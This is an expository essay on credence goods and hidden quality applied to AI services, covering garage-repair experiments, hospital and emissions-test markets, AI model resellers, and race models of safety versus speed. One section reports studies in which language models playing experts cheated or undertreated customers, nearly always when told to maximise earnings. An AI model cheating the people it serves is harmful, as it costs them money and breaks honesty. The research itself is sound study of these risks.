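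Liability requires someone to be responsible for the result. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) argues that people and institutions must take responsibility for scientific claims, even if AI eventually becomes a much better checker. Buyers know whom to blame when a report has a name on it, but the name works like liability in the model only if that person or institution loses something when the result fails.

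The failure also has to be visible. A badly repaired leak comes back within days, but a mistaken claim that an AI model is safe may cause no noticeable problems for years. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) observes that users often can't fully judge the reliability of AI services even after use, much as people who eat dolphin-safe tuna can't tell whether dolphins were harmed in catching it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that liability for a failed service is of little use for such goods, and that economists study labels, disclosure and third-party certification instead.

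The model fits worst when the seller doesn't know the quality either. A mechanic who overcharges knows it, but a laboratory may not know whether its AI system's report is right. Most models of hidden quality leave this out. For example, *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) assumes that researchers privately know the quality of their own work. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, finds that AI systems are better at producing research than at verifying it. Generated code may run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm. A rule against lying does little to prevent such mistakes, because the laboratory can honestly say that it knows of none. The version with costly diagnosis fits better, because the expert stays ignorant unless it pays for a diagnosis. Bester and Dahm also allow for diagnoses that are sometimes wrong, so even an honest expert who makes the diagnosis can recommend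 the wrong treatment.

Second opinions are also less useful if they come from the same AI system, because two reports can then agree without anyone having checked the work. Kuhle models a question with two possible answers, where some papers just report the AI's answer. If half of the papers do this and careful authors, who are right 80% of the time, write the other half, only 40% of all papers are right when the AI is wrong, so a reader who goes with the majority repeats the AI's mistake.

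The garage model also fits poorly when bad work harms people who bought nothing. In the model, the customer bears the whole cost of a bad repair and so looks for prices that lead garages to do good ones. Suppose a full rerun of a safety test costs $400,000 more than a quick read, and prevents average losses of $300,000 to the buyer and $2 million to others. The buyer would choose the quick read, even with a perfect record of checks and an honest laboratory. Making the laboratory compensate the buyer wouldn't change this, because paying an average of $300,000 costs less than the extra $400,000 for the rerun. The laboratory would choose the rerun if it also had to compensate everyone else.

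## Hidden quality in experiments and real markets

In the garage model, a customer who can't judge a repair still gets the right one if the garage has to fix the problem (liability) or can charge only for the part it fitted (verifiability). Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 936 students. Liability worked about as well as the model predicts, but verifiability on its own made almost no difference.

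### The experiment

The students played in groups of eight, four sellers and four customers, for 16 rounds. The numbers were those of the garage example divided by 100, so a cheap treatment cost the seller 2, an expensive one cost 6, and a solved problem was worth 10 to the customer. Each round, sellers posted a price for each treatment and customers decided whether to buy. If a customer bought, the seller learned which treatment the customer needed and chose which one to provide. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 that round. The students earned about 14 euros on average.

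The researchers switched liability, verifiability, competition and reputation on and off, giving 16 combinations. With competition, customers saw all four sellers' prices and could choose a seller; otherwise the computer paired each customer with one at random. With reputation, customers could recognise a seller who had treated them before, but they never learned how that seller had treated anyone else.

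The table shows the share of customers who bought and, among buyers who needed the expensive treatment, the share who got the cheap one. The rows with liability show only purchases, because liability rules out this undertreatment.

| | Paired, anonymous | Paired, with reputation | Competition, anonymous | Competition, with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protection: bought | 45% | 63% | 73% | 85% |
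| Neither protection: undertreated | 53% | 56% | 73% | 64% |
| Verifiability: bought | 50% | 60% | 88% | 93% |
| Verifiability: undertreated | 60% | 38% | 53% | 36% |
| Liability: bought | 82% | 76% | 99% | 98% |
| Liability and verifiability: bought | 82% | 76% | 98% | 99% |

For the first column, the model predicts no trade without liability or verifiability, and full trade with the right treatment for everyone if either one applies. The market with neither protection didn't collapse, and players achieved 18% of the possible gains from trade. Verifiability didn't improve on that, at 16%, but with liability players achieved 84%.

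The unprotected market survived partly because some sellers were honest. In the paired, anonymous version, 27% of them gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although cheating would have earned them more. Customers were also slow to learn. They made 1.00 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have received for staying out. In the round after a treatment that worked, 57% bought again, compared with 32% after an undertreatment. But half of the time a customer needs only the cheap treatment, and then the customer can't tell a cheat from an honest seller.

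### Why verifiability did so little

Verifiability keeps sellers honest only if they earn the same profit on both treatments. In the paired, anonymous market with verifiability, sellers posted prices that met this condition about 4% of the time. The most common offer, at 38%, was 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. This looks fair because the seller and the customer would each earn 3 on average if the seller treated customers honestly. But the seller makes 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, so after customers accept, the seller earns more by giving them all the cheap one.

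Even when sellers did post equal markups, about 40% of the customers who needed the cheap treatment got the expensive one. If the prices are 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 either way, but a customer who needs the cheap treatment ends up with 6 after getting it and 2 after getting the expensive one. A seller who resents earning less than the customer can equalize their earnings by providing the expensive treatment, without losing any money. The model assumes that nobody does this, but some of these students apparently did. In a companion study, the same researchers found that only a minority of sellers cared purely about their own earnings.

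Such feelings have less influence under liability, which rules out undertreatment. A seller who overtreats loses 4 without hurting the customer, who pays the higher price either way. Customers paid more on average under liability than with neither protection (7.8 compared with 7.1), but they also earned about twice as much.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer had suggested asking the mechanic for the old part, but the experiment made them doubt that advice. Verifiability looks more useful in the last column of the table, where customers could both compare sellers and remember them. Undertreatment there was 36% with verifiability and 64% without it, and players achieved 46% of the possible gains rather than 14%. A regression on all the data also links the combination of verifiability and reputation to less undertreatment. For a laboratory that sells research, this suggests that a record of checks is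 more valuable if buyers can use it to choose their next supplier.

The software in the experiment enforced liability by removing the option to undertreat, so the result doesn't predict what a liability law would do. Under a real law, customers would have to notice the failure, prove who caused it and collect the money. Dulleck and colleagues point out that even when a patient knows a treatment failed, a court may be unable to measure the failure, as with pain.

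### What competition changed

With neither protection, competition cut the average price paid from 7.1 to 5.4 and brought in many more customers. Service may have got worse, since undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, although the difference isn't statistically significant. Players achieved about the same share of the possible gains as they did without competition.

With liability, competition was much better for customers. Nearly all of them bought, and their average earnings rose from 2.1 to 4.6. Sellers couldn't save money by treating customers badly, so they could compete only by accepting smaller profits. They earned 1.2 per round, less than they would have earned by staying out.

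Reputation without competition reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% when neither protection applied, but it didn't reduce undertreatment. Earlier experiments on experience goods found much larger effects. One likely reason is that customers in those experiments always found out when they had been cheated, while here they often couldn't tell.

The students rarely overtreated anyone, whereas in medicine overtreatment seems to be the main problem. Dulleck and colleagues suggest several reasons. Insurers usually pay the bill, so patients worry less about it. Doctors often can't set their own prices, and the prices set for them may happen to reward the larger treatment. A doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis can do more to avoid being sued.

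### Language models in the same market

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* repeated the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, playing all the experts and customers in a single round. Across 40 simulated markets in each setting, every customer bought when the experts were liable, and none did otherwise. The customers had good reason not to buy without liability, because experts told to maximise their own earnings cheated almost whenever they could, and experts with no stated goal often cheated too.

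People were more trusting and more honest. With neither protection, 66% of human customers bought from human experts, but only 44% bought from Claude when it had instructions to maximise the expert's earnings. With liability, 78% bought in both cases.

In the same paper, human experts could also hand their decisions to Claude and choose its goal. With neither protection, 80% of customers bought if they could see the chosen goal and 66% if they couldn't. Customers who could see it moved towards experts whose model aimed to maximise the total earnings of both sides. The result is promising, but the researchers guaranteed that the displayed goal was the real one. A company that says its AI system puts customers first has to prove it, which is another problem of hidden quality.

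In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the markets for 16 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and compared the results with those of the students in 2011. All of the markets below had competition. Each cell gives the share of customers who bought, followed by the share undertreated.

| | Students | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
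|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protection, anonymous | 73%, 73% | 77%, 100% | 100%, 2% |
| Neither protection, with reputation | 85%, 64% | 88%, 87% | 99%, 5% |
| Verifiability, anonymous | 88%, 53% | 99%, 100% | 94%, 0% |
| Verifiability, with reputation | 93%, 36% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 2% |

The GPT-5.1 customers looked at the prices and ignored the markups. Many stayed out of the market in the early rounds. Experts then lowered their prices until nearly everyone entered, but kept undertreating them. With verifiability and no reputation, the average price paid fell to 2.7, compared with 5.2 among the students. A price of 2.7 is less than half the cost of providing an expensive treatment, so customers had little reason to expect one.

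Telling experts to care about fairness mattered more than any of the market rules. Experts given that instruction almost never undertreated anyone. But in markets with neither protection and no reputation, they earned nothing on average, while experts with no stated goal earned 2.0 per round. An owner who wants profit has little reason to ask for fairness in that market. With verifiability, the fair experts earned slightly more than the others. All four experts in a market had the same instructions, so the simulations don't show who would win if fair and selfish experts competed.

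Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. The models also had instructions to pretend to be participants in an experiment, which isn't how a company would set up an AI system to do its purchasing.

### Hospitals, emissions tests and injectable drugs

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to change one condition at a time, but there is good evidence that markups matter. Dulleck and colleagues cite Iizuka's study of Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe. After adjusting for patients' health, the study found that doctors tended to prescribe drugs with higher markups. Dulleck and colleagues also cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. This gap is consistent with better-informed patients getting less overtreatment, though doctors and their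 families may also differ from other people in health or in attitude to surgery.

British hospitals provide evidence on the effects of competition. From 1991, the government made National Health Service (NHS) hospitals compete for contracts from health authorities and some family doctors. These buyers could negotiate prices and see how long patients waited, but they knew much less about the quality of care, and hospitals' death rates weren't public. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) compared hospitals that had many potential rivals nearby with hospitals that had few, both while the government promoted competition and later, when it played competition down. The paper measured quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days. This measure is useful because ambulances usually take these patients to a nearby hospital, so patients don't choose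 the hospital and hospitals can't easily choose their patients.

Where competition was stronger, waiting times fell and more heart-attack patients died. The researchers concluded that hospitals had cut quality that was hidden from buyers to improve waiting times, which buyers could see. This is the same problem as paying teachers for test scores, except that buyers rather than a manager rewarded the visible part of the job.

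The NHS tried competition again in 2006 under different rules. Patients could choose among hospitals for planned treatment, the government set a fixed price for each treatment, and the public could see more information about quality. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared areas with more and less scope for competition before and after the reform. Where there was more scope, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, and hospitals spent no more on them.

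Together, the two studies are good evidence that competition's effect on hidden quality depends on the rules. They can't show which rule mattered most, because the price system and the published information changed at about the same time. Heart-attack patients had no more choice of hospital after 2006 than before, so if competition saved their lives, it probably did so by improving how hospitals were run in general.

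Limits on price don't always protect quality. In New York State, private garages carry out the required emissions tests on cars, and the state limits what they can charge. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

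The owner of a dirty car wants it to pass its emissions test, and most of the harm from its exhaust falls on other people. So the garages competed by offering the lenient tests that customers wanted. Telling customers which garages were strictest would probably have made things worse.

Prices are free to fall for generic injectable drugs, which include many anaesthetics and cancer treatments. Hospitals can compare prices for products that regulators treat as equivalent, but they can't see how well each factory maintains its equipment or keeps its production lines sterile. Woodcock and Wosinska (2013), in *Economic and Technological Drivers of Generic Sterile Injectable Drug Shortages*, argue that buyers can't observe or reward quality, so manufacturers have reason to spend as little on it as they can. When a factory then has to stop production to fix a problem, there may be no other manufacturer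 to replace its output. In *Drug Shortages: Root Causes and Potential Solutions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (2019) studied 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 and found that 62% of the shortages followed a manufacturing or quality problem.

This evidence is weaker than the hospital evidence because there is no similar market with visible quality to compare it with. Low prices can also cause shortages by leaving only one or two manufacturers with no spare capacity.

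| Market | What buyers could see | Could the price fall? | Where competition was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, neither protection | Prices and their own earnings | Yes | Lower prices, no better treatment |
| NHS in the 1990s | Prices and waiting times | Yes | Shorter waits, more deaths |
| NHS after 2006 | Waiting times and more about quality | No | Fewer deaths |
| Emissions tests | Whether their car passed | Only within limits | More lenient tests |

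Sellers compete on whatever buyers can see and care about. Price is usually the easiest thing to see when sellers are free to lower it, and cutting hidden quality helps them charge less. Under a fixed price, sellers have to attract buyers in some other way, which helps if buyers can see quality and want it, as in the later NHS reform. In emissions testing, however, what buyers wanted was bad for everyone else.

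Customers of AI developers can see prices, speed and scores on public tests, and developers are free to cut prices. For checks that protect customers, this market looks more like the NHS of the 1990s than the NHS after 2006, and publishing results that outsiders can verify would bring it closer to the later NHS. For checks that protect other people, emissions testing may be a better comparison, because some customers would rather have a model that refuses fewer requests, and a developer that tests strictly could lose them.

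### Cheap models under expensive names

The most direct evidence of hidden quality in AI services comes from resellers. Developers let other companies' software send text to their models and receive answers, usually for a price per token. Resellers act as intermediaries between developers and customers, and many charge less than the developer or serve countries where the developer doesn't sell. The customer asks for a particular model but can't see which model wrote the answer, so a reseller can send the request to a cheaper one and keep the difference.

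Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested three of the services, with eight models at each, mainly using a fingerprinting program that sends a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. One service sold GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

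The program is fairly accurate. When the researchers tried it on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Error alone is therefore unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, so the 46% figure overstates how often customers seemed to get a cheaper model.

Getting the right model didn't guarantee good service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, had the correct fingerprint at all three resellers, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions there, compared with 84% when the researchers bought it directly from Google. They suspect that the resellers limited how much the model could reason before answering, which would save money.

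Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answers correctly and cheaper models often get wrong. They asked each reseller every question five times and compared its score with the official one. They flagged 7 of the 10 resellers that charged less than the developer, and 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, a difference that large could still be chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy, but 24 cases are too few to rule one out. Paying more is at best weak protection, since both audits found problems at resellers that charged the full official price.

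Both audits compared resellers with the developers' own services, so they don't show whether leading developers deliver what they advertise. Many of the resellers also had little reputation to lose. Of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and 4 had shut down by the time the paper was written.

### How much a customer can detect

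An ordinary customer would find many of these substitutions hard to notice. The model that one reseller sold as GPT-4o mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B score 45% and 43% on a set of difficult science questions, so a customer who tried only those questions would not notice the substitution. The difference is larger on competition mathematics, where they score 14% and 3%.

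A reseller can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. Wu and colleagues simulated this by mixing real answers from expensive and cheap models. Their test flagged every mix in which a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers came from Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 4% of those in which a quarter came from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra. Even when half the answers came from Luna, the test missed about one case in five. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers had chosen the questions using answers from the same cheap models.

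Passing a test today is weak evidence that a reseller will pass next month. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model. They flagged 9 combinations both times, but 5 lost their flag and 2 gained one. Some of these changes were probably noise, since several of the lost flags had rested on small differences. Other changes were large. One reseller that charged the full price matched the official score for Astra in the first round and fell 25 percentage points short in the second. A reseller can change its supplier overnight, so reselling models is more like the restaurant kitchen than the used car.

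A low score also doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model. The reseller may have added its own instructions, for example, or its service may have refused more questions. One reseller was no longer flagged when the researchers left out questions that the model had refused to answer. Customers can learn from the tests that they aren't getting what the developer sells, but usually not why. The tests also require access to the official service, but some customers use a reseller to avoid paying for that service, and others can't get it at all.

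### Paying for tokens that nobody can count

A seller can also inflate the bill, which is overcharging in the garage model. A customer pays the price per token times the number of tokens, and can see the price but often has to take the number on trust. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million input tokens and a reseller charges $5. If the reseller reports 3,000 tokens for a request that the developer would count as 1,000, a thousand such requests cost $15 from the reseller and $10 from the developer. The reseller still looks half as expensive to anyone comparing price lists.

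Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to the resellers and to the developers. For one short question, the official service reported 36 input tokens, while three resellers reported about 4,400. In total, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens per request. Six resellers let customers check their account balance, and all six charged the listed price for the tokens they reported, to the cent. One of those six was also among the five that reported extra tokens, so its customers paid for them. Most of the extra tokens were cached, meaning the system had already processed and stored that text. Developers usually charge less for cached tokens, so the bill may rise by a smaller proportion than the token count.

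The surplus could be real. A reseller may add thousands of words of its own instructions to every request, which the model does process, so the customer pays for text they didn't ask for and can't read. The customer can't tell from the bill whether this happened or the reseller made up the number.

Developers that charge for reasoning the customer can't read could in principle overstate the amount too, but neither audit tested this. One proposed remedy is for the developer to sign each answer digitally, so that a reseller can't change it unnoticed. A signature can show which company produced an answer and what token count it reported but, as Wu and colleagues observe, not that the company counted correctly.

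## Race models in which safety work costs speed

In the markets described so far, sellers could cut quality because buyers couldn't see it. Developers racing to build a powerful technology may cut safety even when everyone can see what they are doing. Being first is profitable, safety work slows a developer down, and a disaster harms everyone, so the developer that causes it suffers only part of the harm. When one developer cuts safety, the others also have a reason to cut it. Economists call this a race to the bottom, in which all the developers end up with less safety than they would like and none gains a lead.

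### Two teams and one prize

Much of the later work builds on a short model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins by building its AI first.
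- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish, so their safety doesn't matter.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. A win is worth about 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. The cut also makes its AI slightly more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from another cut of 0.01 are both 0.005.

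The chance of a disaster is then 50%. Each team still wins half the time, but its average payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety. Being able to work out exactly how much safety the other has chosen doesn't help either team.

With n teams that know nobody's capability, the level of safety is

s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

A higher µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than corner-cutting. More enmity between teams makes it more dangerous. Adding teams does too, because a team's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and a team rarely wins when there are many.

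The table gives the chance of a disaster in some other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

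### What rivals know about each other

In this model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. With two teams and e = 1, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability, so a team at 0.4 chooses 0.2.

When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and e = 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, the second team could overtake it by choosing a little under 0.4, and would accept the risk because losing is worth nothing to it. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the second team couldn't win even if it took no precautions. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so closer races are more dangerous.

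The assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability is unusual, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it fitted AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. It fits today's leading developers less well, since they can compare their models on public tests.

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a contest between two states in which luck also matters. Better performance raises a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When both states' capabilities are public, the states compete less if they are far apart and cut safety sharply if they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small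 lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. So this model doesn't support a general rule that rivals should keep their progress secret.

### The number of competitors

Adding teams usually raises the risk in Armstrong's model, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If capability matters enough, this effect outweighs the extra competition. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of a disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

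In Polborn's model (*Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, 2025), a single developer is the safest, two rivals are typically the most reckless, and further rivals make things safer again. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. All players end up with the same restrictions, because a player that is stricter than the loosest one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. The player who most wants to win determines how loose the restrictions are.

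More rivals improve safety because each player has less to gain from a small advantage. In the simplest version, a player whose technology becomes 1% stronger raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points against one equal rival, but by only 0.16 points against four. The expected harm from the extra danger shrinks much less, if avoiding the catastrophe matters much more to players than winning.

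The two models differ mainly in whose carelessness matters. In Armstrong's, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a team with many rivals can cut safety with little added risk to itself. In Polborn's, every player's technology goes into use, and a player's own recklessness can destroy it whether or not it wins. AI developers are probably closer to Polborn's case in this respect, since several of them have powerful models in use at the same time. But in Polborn's model the only drawback of restrictions is lost strength, whereas real safety work also uses staff and computing power.

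Polborn later co-wrote a model in which safety work slows a firm down, and its result on the number of competing firms is the opposite of the earlier one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

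When more firms split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose two firms have 50 units each, and each spends 20 on speed and 30 on safety. If five firms have 20 units each instead, and each spends 12 on speed and 8 on safety, total spending on speed rises from 40 to 60. AGI arrives sooner, and the firm that builds it has put 8 units into safety instead of 30.

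### Racing for something not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, the race becomes so dangerous that even winning it is bad on average, yet firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win.

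Suppose five equally matched firms are racing to build AGI. The winner would earn $10 billion if its AGI is safe, but a catastrophe would cost each firm $100 billion, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% whoever wins.

| | Average result for one firm |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI | $0 |
| The firm wins | −$12 billion |
| The firm races with a one in five chance of winning | −$18.4 billion |
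| The firm drops out and the others race | −$20 billion |

Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none gains by being the only one to quit the race. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, which are both speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could be catastrophic.

The example assumes that dropping out doesn't slow the others down or make them safer. But in the 2026 model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, the others should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. For the same reason, a firm might welcome a rule that binds everyone. This could help explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in the race, although they may have other motives.

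The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, they also make AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe, because each firm can put more into both safety and speed. Above it, they make a catastrophe more likely. A plausible reason is that all of a firm's rivals get faster too, and a firm that expects the race to end soon, probably with someone else winning, has little reason to hold anything back for safety. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms and increase it when there are few. UChicago Harris reports that the researchers see some merit in limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

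### When safety gets cheaper

If researchers found a much cheaper way to make AI systems safe and told every developer about it, the systems might still be just as risky a few years later. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of a race model with Robert Trager and colleagues, uses this example to explain how that could happen.

A developer with 100 units of computing power might use 40 for safety and 60 for performance. If a new method achieves the same safety with 20 units, the developer could keep using 40 and have a safer system, or move the other 20 to performance. If its rivals move their freed units to performance, it has to do the same to keep up. More powerful systems may also be harder to make safe, and the old level of safety would then take more than 20 units.

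This is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. The added risk usually cancels only part of the benefit, as with seat belts, but under competition it can cancel all of it. In rare cases in the model, a safety method that slows developers less even raises the total risk, though Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice.

Making safety less expensive always helps if developers can't easily buy more performance. Developers that care little about safety may already have reached the maximum performance they can get, and would then have nothing else to spend the savings on. A small improvement in safety methods therefore does the most good where developers care least about safety. More cautious developers could spend the savings on performance instead, so only a large improvement is certain to make them safer.

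Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, apply the same tradeoff to the price of computing power. A firm's performance depends on the computing power it spends on performance. Its safety depends on what it spends on safety, but may fall as its performance rises:

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

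Safety here means the odds against a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one, or a 10% chance of disaster. A and B are constants, α and β measure how well each kind of spending works, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and computing becomes cheap enough that a firm doubles both kinds of spending. If θ is 0.5, the chance of a disaster falls from 10% to about 9%. If θ is 2, it rises to about 14%, because the added performance raises the risk more than the added safety spending lowers it. In general, when identical firms compete, a higher price for computing makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI, so the model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

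Subsidies can also raise or lower the risk of a disaster. In Armstrong's model, a leader that is 0.6 ahead, with e = 1, chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of a disaster is 40%. A subsidy that brings the second team 0.3 closer raises that chance to 70%, while the same help for the leader lowers it to 10%. Jensen and colleagues likewise find that helping the laggard is a mistake when safety greatly reduces performance, because the firms then skimp on safety to beat each other. When safety reduces performance little or not at all, a closer race does little damage, and helping the laggard can be better.

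In the simulations, subsidising the more cautious firm often reduces safety if that firm is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals. A very large subsidy to a single firm works better, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured firm can focus on safety. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If a more powerful system also earned the winner more money, the favoured firm might keep spending on performance after its rivals had given up.

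### People playing the race

The models assume that developers calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant.

In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

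A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At 90%, two players who always chose unsafe development would earn about 7 units each on average, compared with 59 for two who always chose safe. But a player who expected a safe opponent could win with a single unsafe choice. In a nine-round race, that player would face only a 10% risk of a setback and earn about 99 units on average.

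Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% groups, but they found none. They had also expected people who like gambling to take more risks in the race, but those people didn't. They added the 10% group later, and it had a much larger share of South Africans than the other groups. The gap between this group and the rest isn't statistically significant after adjusting for participants' nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

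The opponent's previous choice mattered more. Participants had more than twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea of a race to the bottom, but the researchers found it by exploring the data after their planned tests had failed.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the odds that a participant would make an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out participants' first choices. After participants had made an unsafe choice themselves, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to make another than those who were behind.

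In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the race models a disaster hurts everyone. Every participant also had a rival, so the results can't show whether people would have acted more safely without one. Still, they suggest that a developer's safety choices may depend heavily on what it sees its competitors do.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and found large differences between them. Adding a third, fourth or fifth player had no consistent effect. Models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected earnings, so their choices are poor evidence about strategy.

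### Do unsafe systems sell?

The main objection to these models is that an unsafe product is often a bad product. Few people would buy a self-driving car that crashes, so a car maker that skimps on safety doesn't get ahead. Jensen and colleagues allow for this. If the market rewards only safe systems, θ is small or even negative, and the conflict between safety and performance mostly disappears.

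In Armstrong's model, the objection changes the rule for winning. There, each unit of safety takes a full unit off a team's score. Suppose instead that customers, investors or regulators favour safer teams, so that a unit of safety takes off only k units, and the team with the highest c − k × s wins. With two teams that know nobody's capability and µ = e = 1, the chance of a disaster changes as follows:

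| Net cost of a unit of safety (k) | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 (the original model) | 50% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.5 or less | 0% |

In this example, customers only need to make up for half of the speed a team loses to safety work, so the market doesn't have to make safety profitable in itself. If k is negative, safety helps a team win, and competition makes the race safer.

As with the taxi inspections, customers reward only safety that they can see and that protects them. Any punishment for an unsafe system also has to come before the race is won. If a system works well for customers until it causes a disaster, the punishment will come too late to stop its developer from winning.

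The tradeoff partly applies even to self-driving cars. Jensen and colleagues point out that a company also decides where its cars may drive themselves. A car that drives itself only on highways is easier to make safe but less useful than one that can also handle city streets. A company under pressure from rivals might allow self-driving in cities too early, even if it has built the safest car it can.

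The same distinction applies to checks on automated research. A developer that reruns an experiment and finds that a promising training method doesn't work avoids wasting months on it, so the check may speed the developer up. In the race model, k is then negative, and a developer in a race has more reason to run the check. A test of whether an AI model would help someone attack a water company usually doesn't improve the next AI model. It delays the release, and most of the people it protects aren't customers. Race models predict that competition will lead developers to cut back on this second kind of check first.

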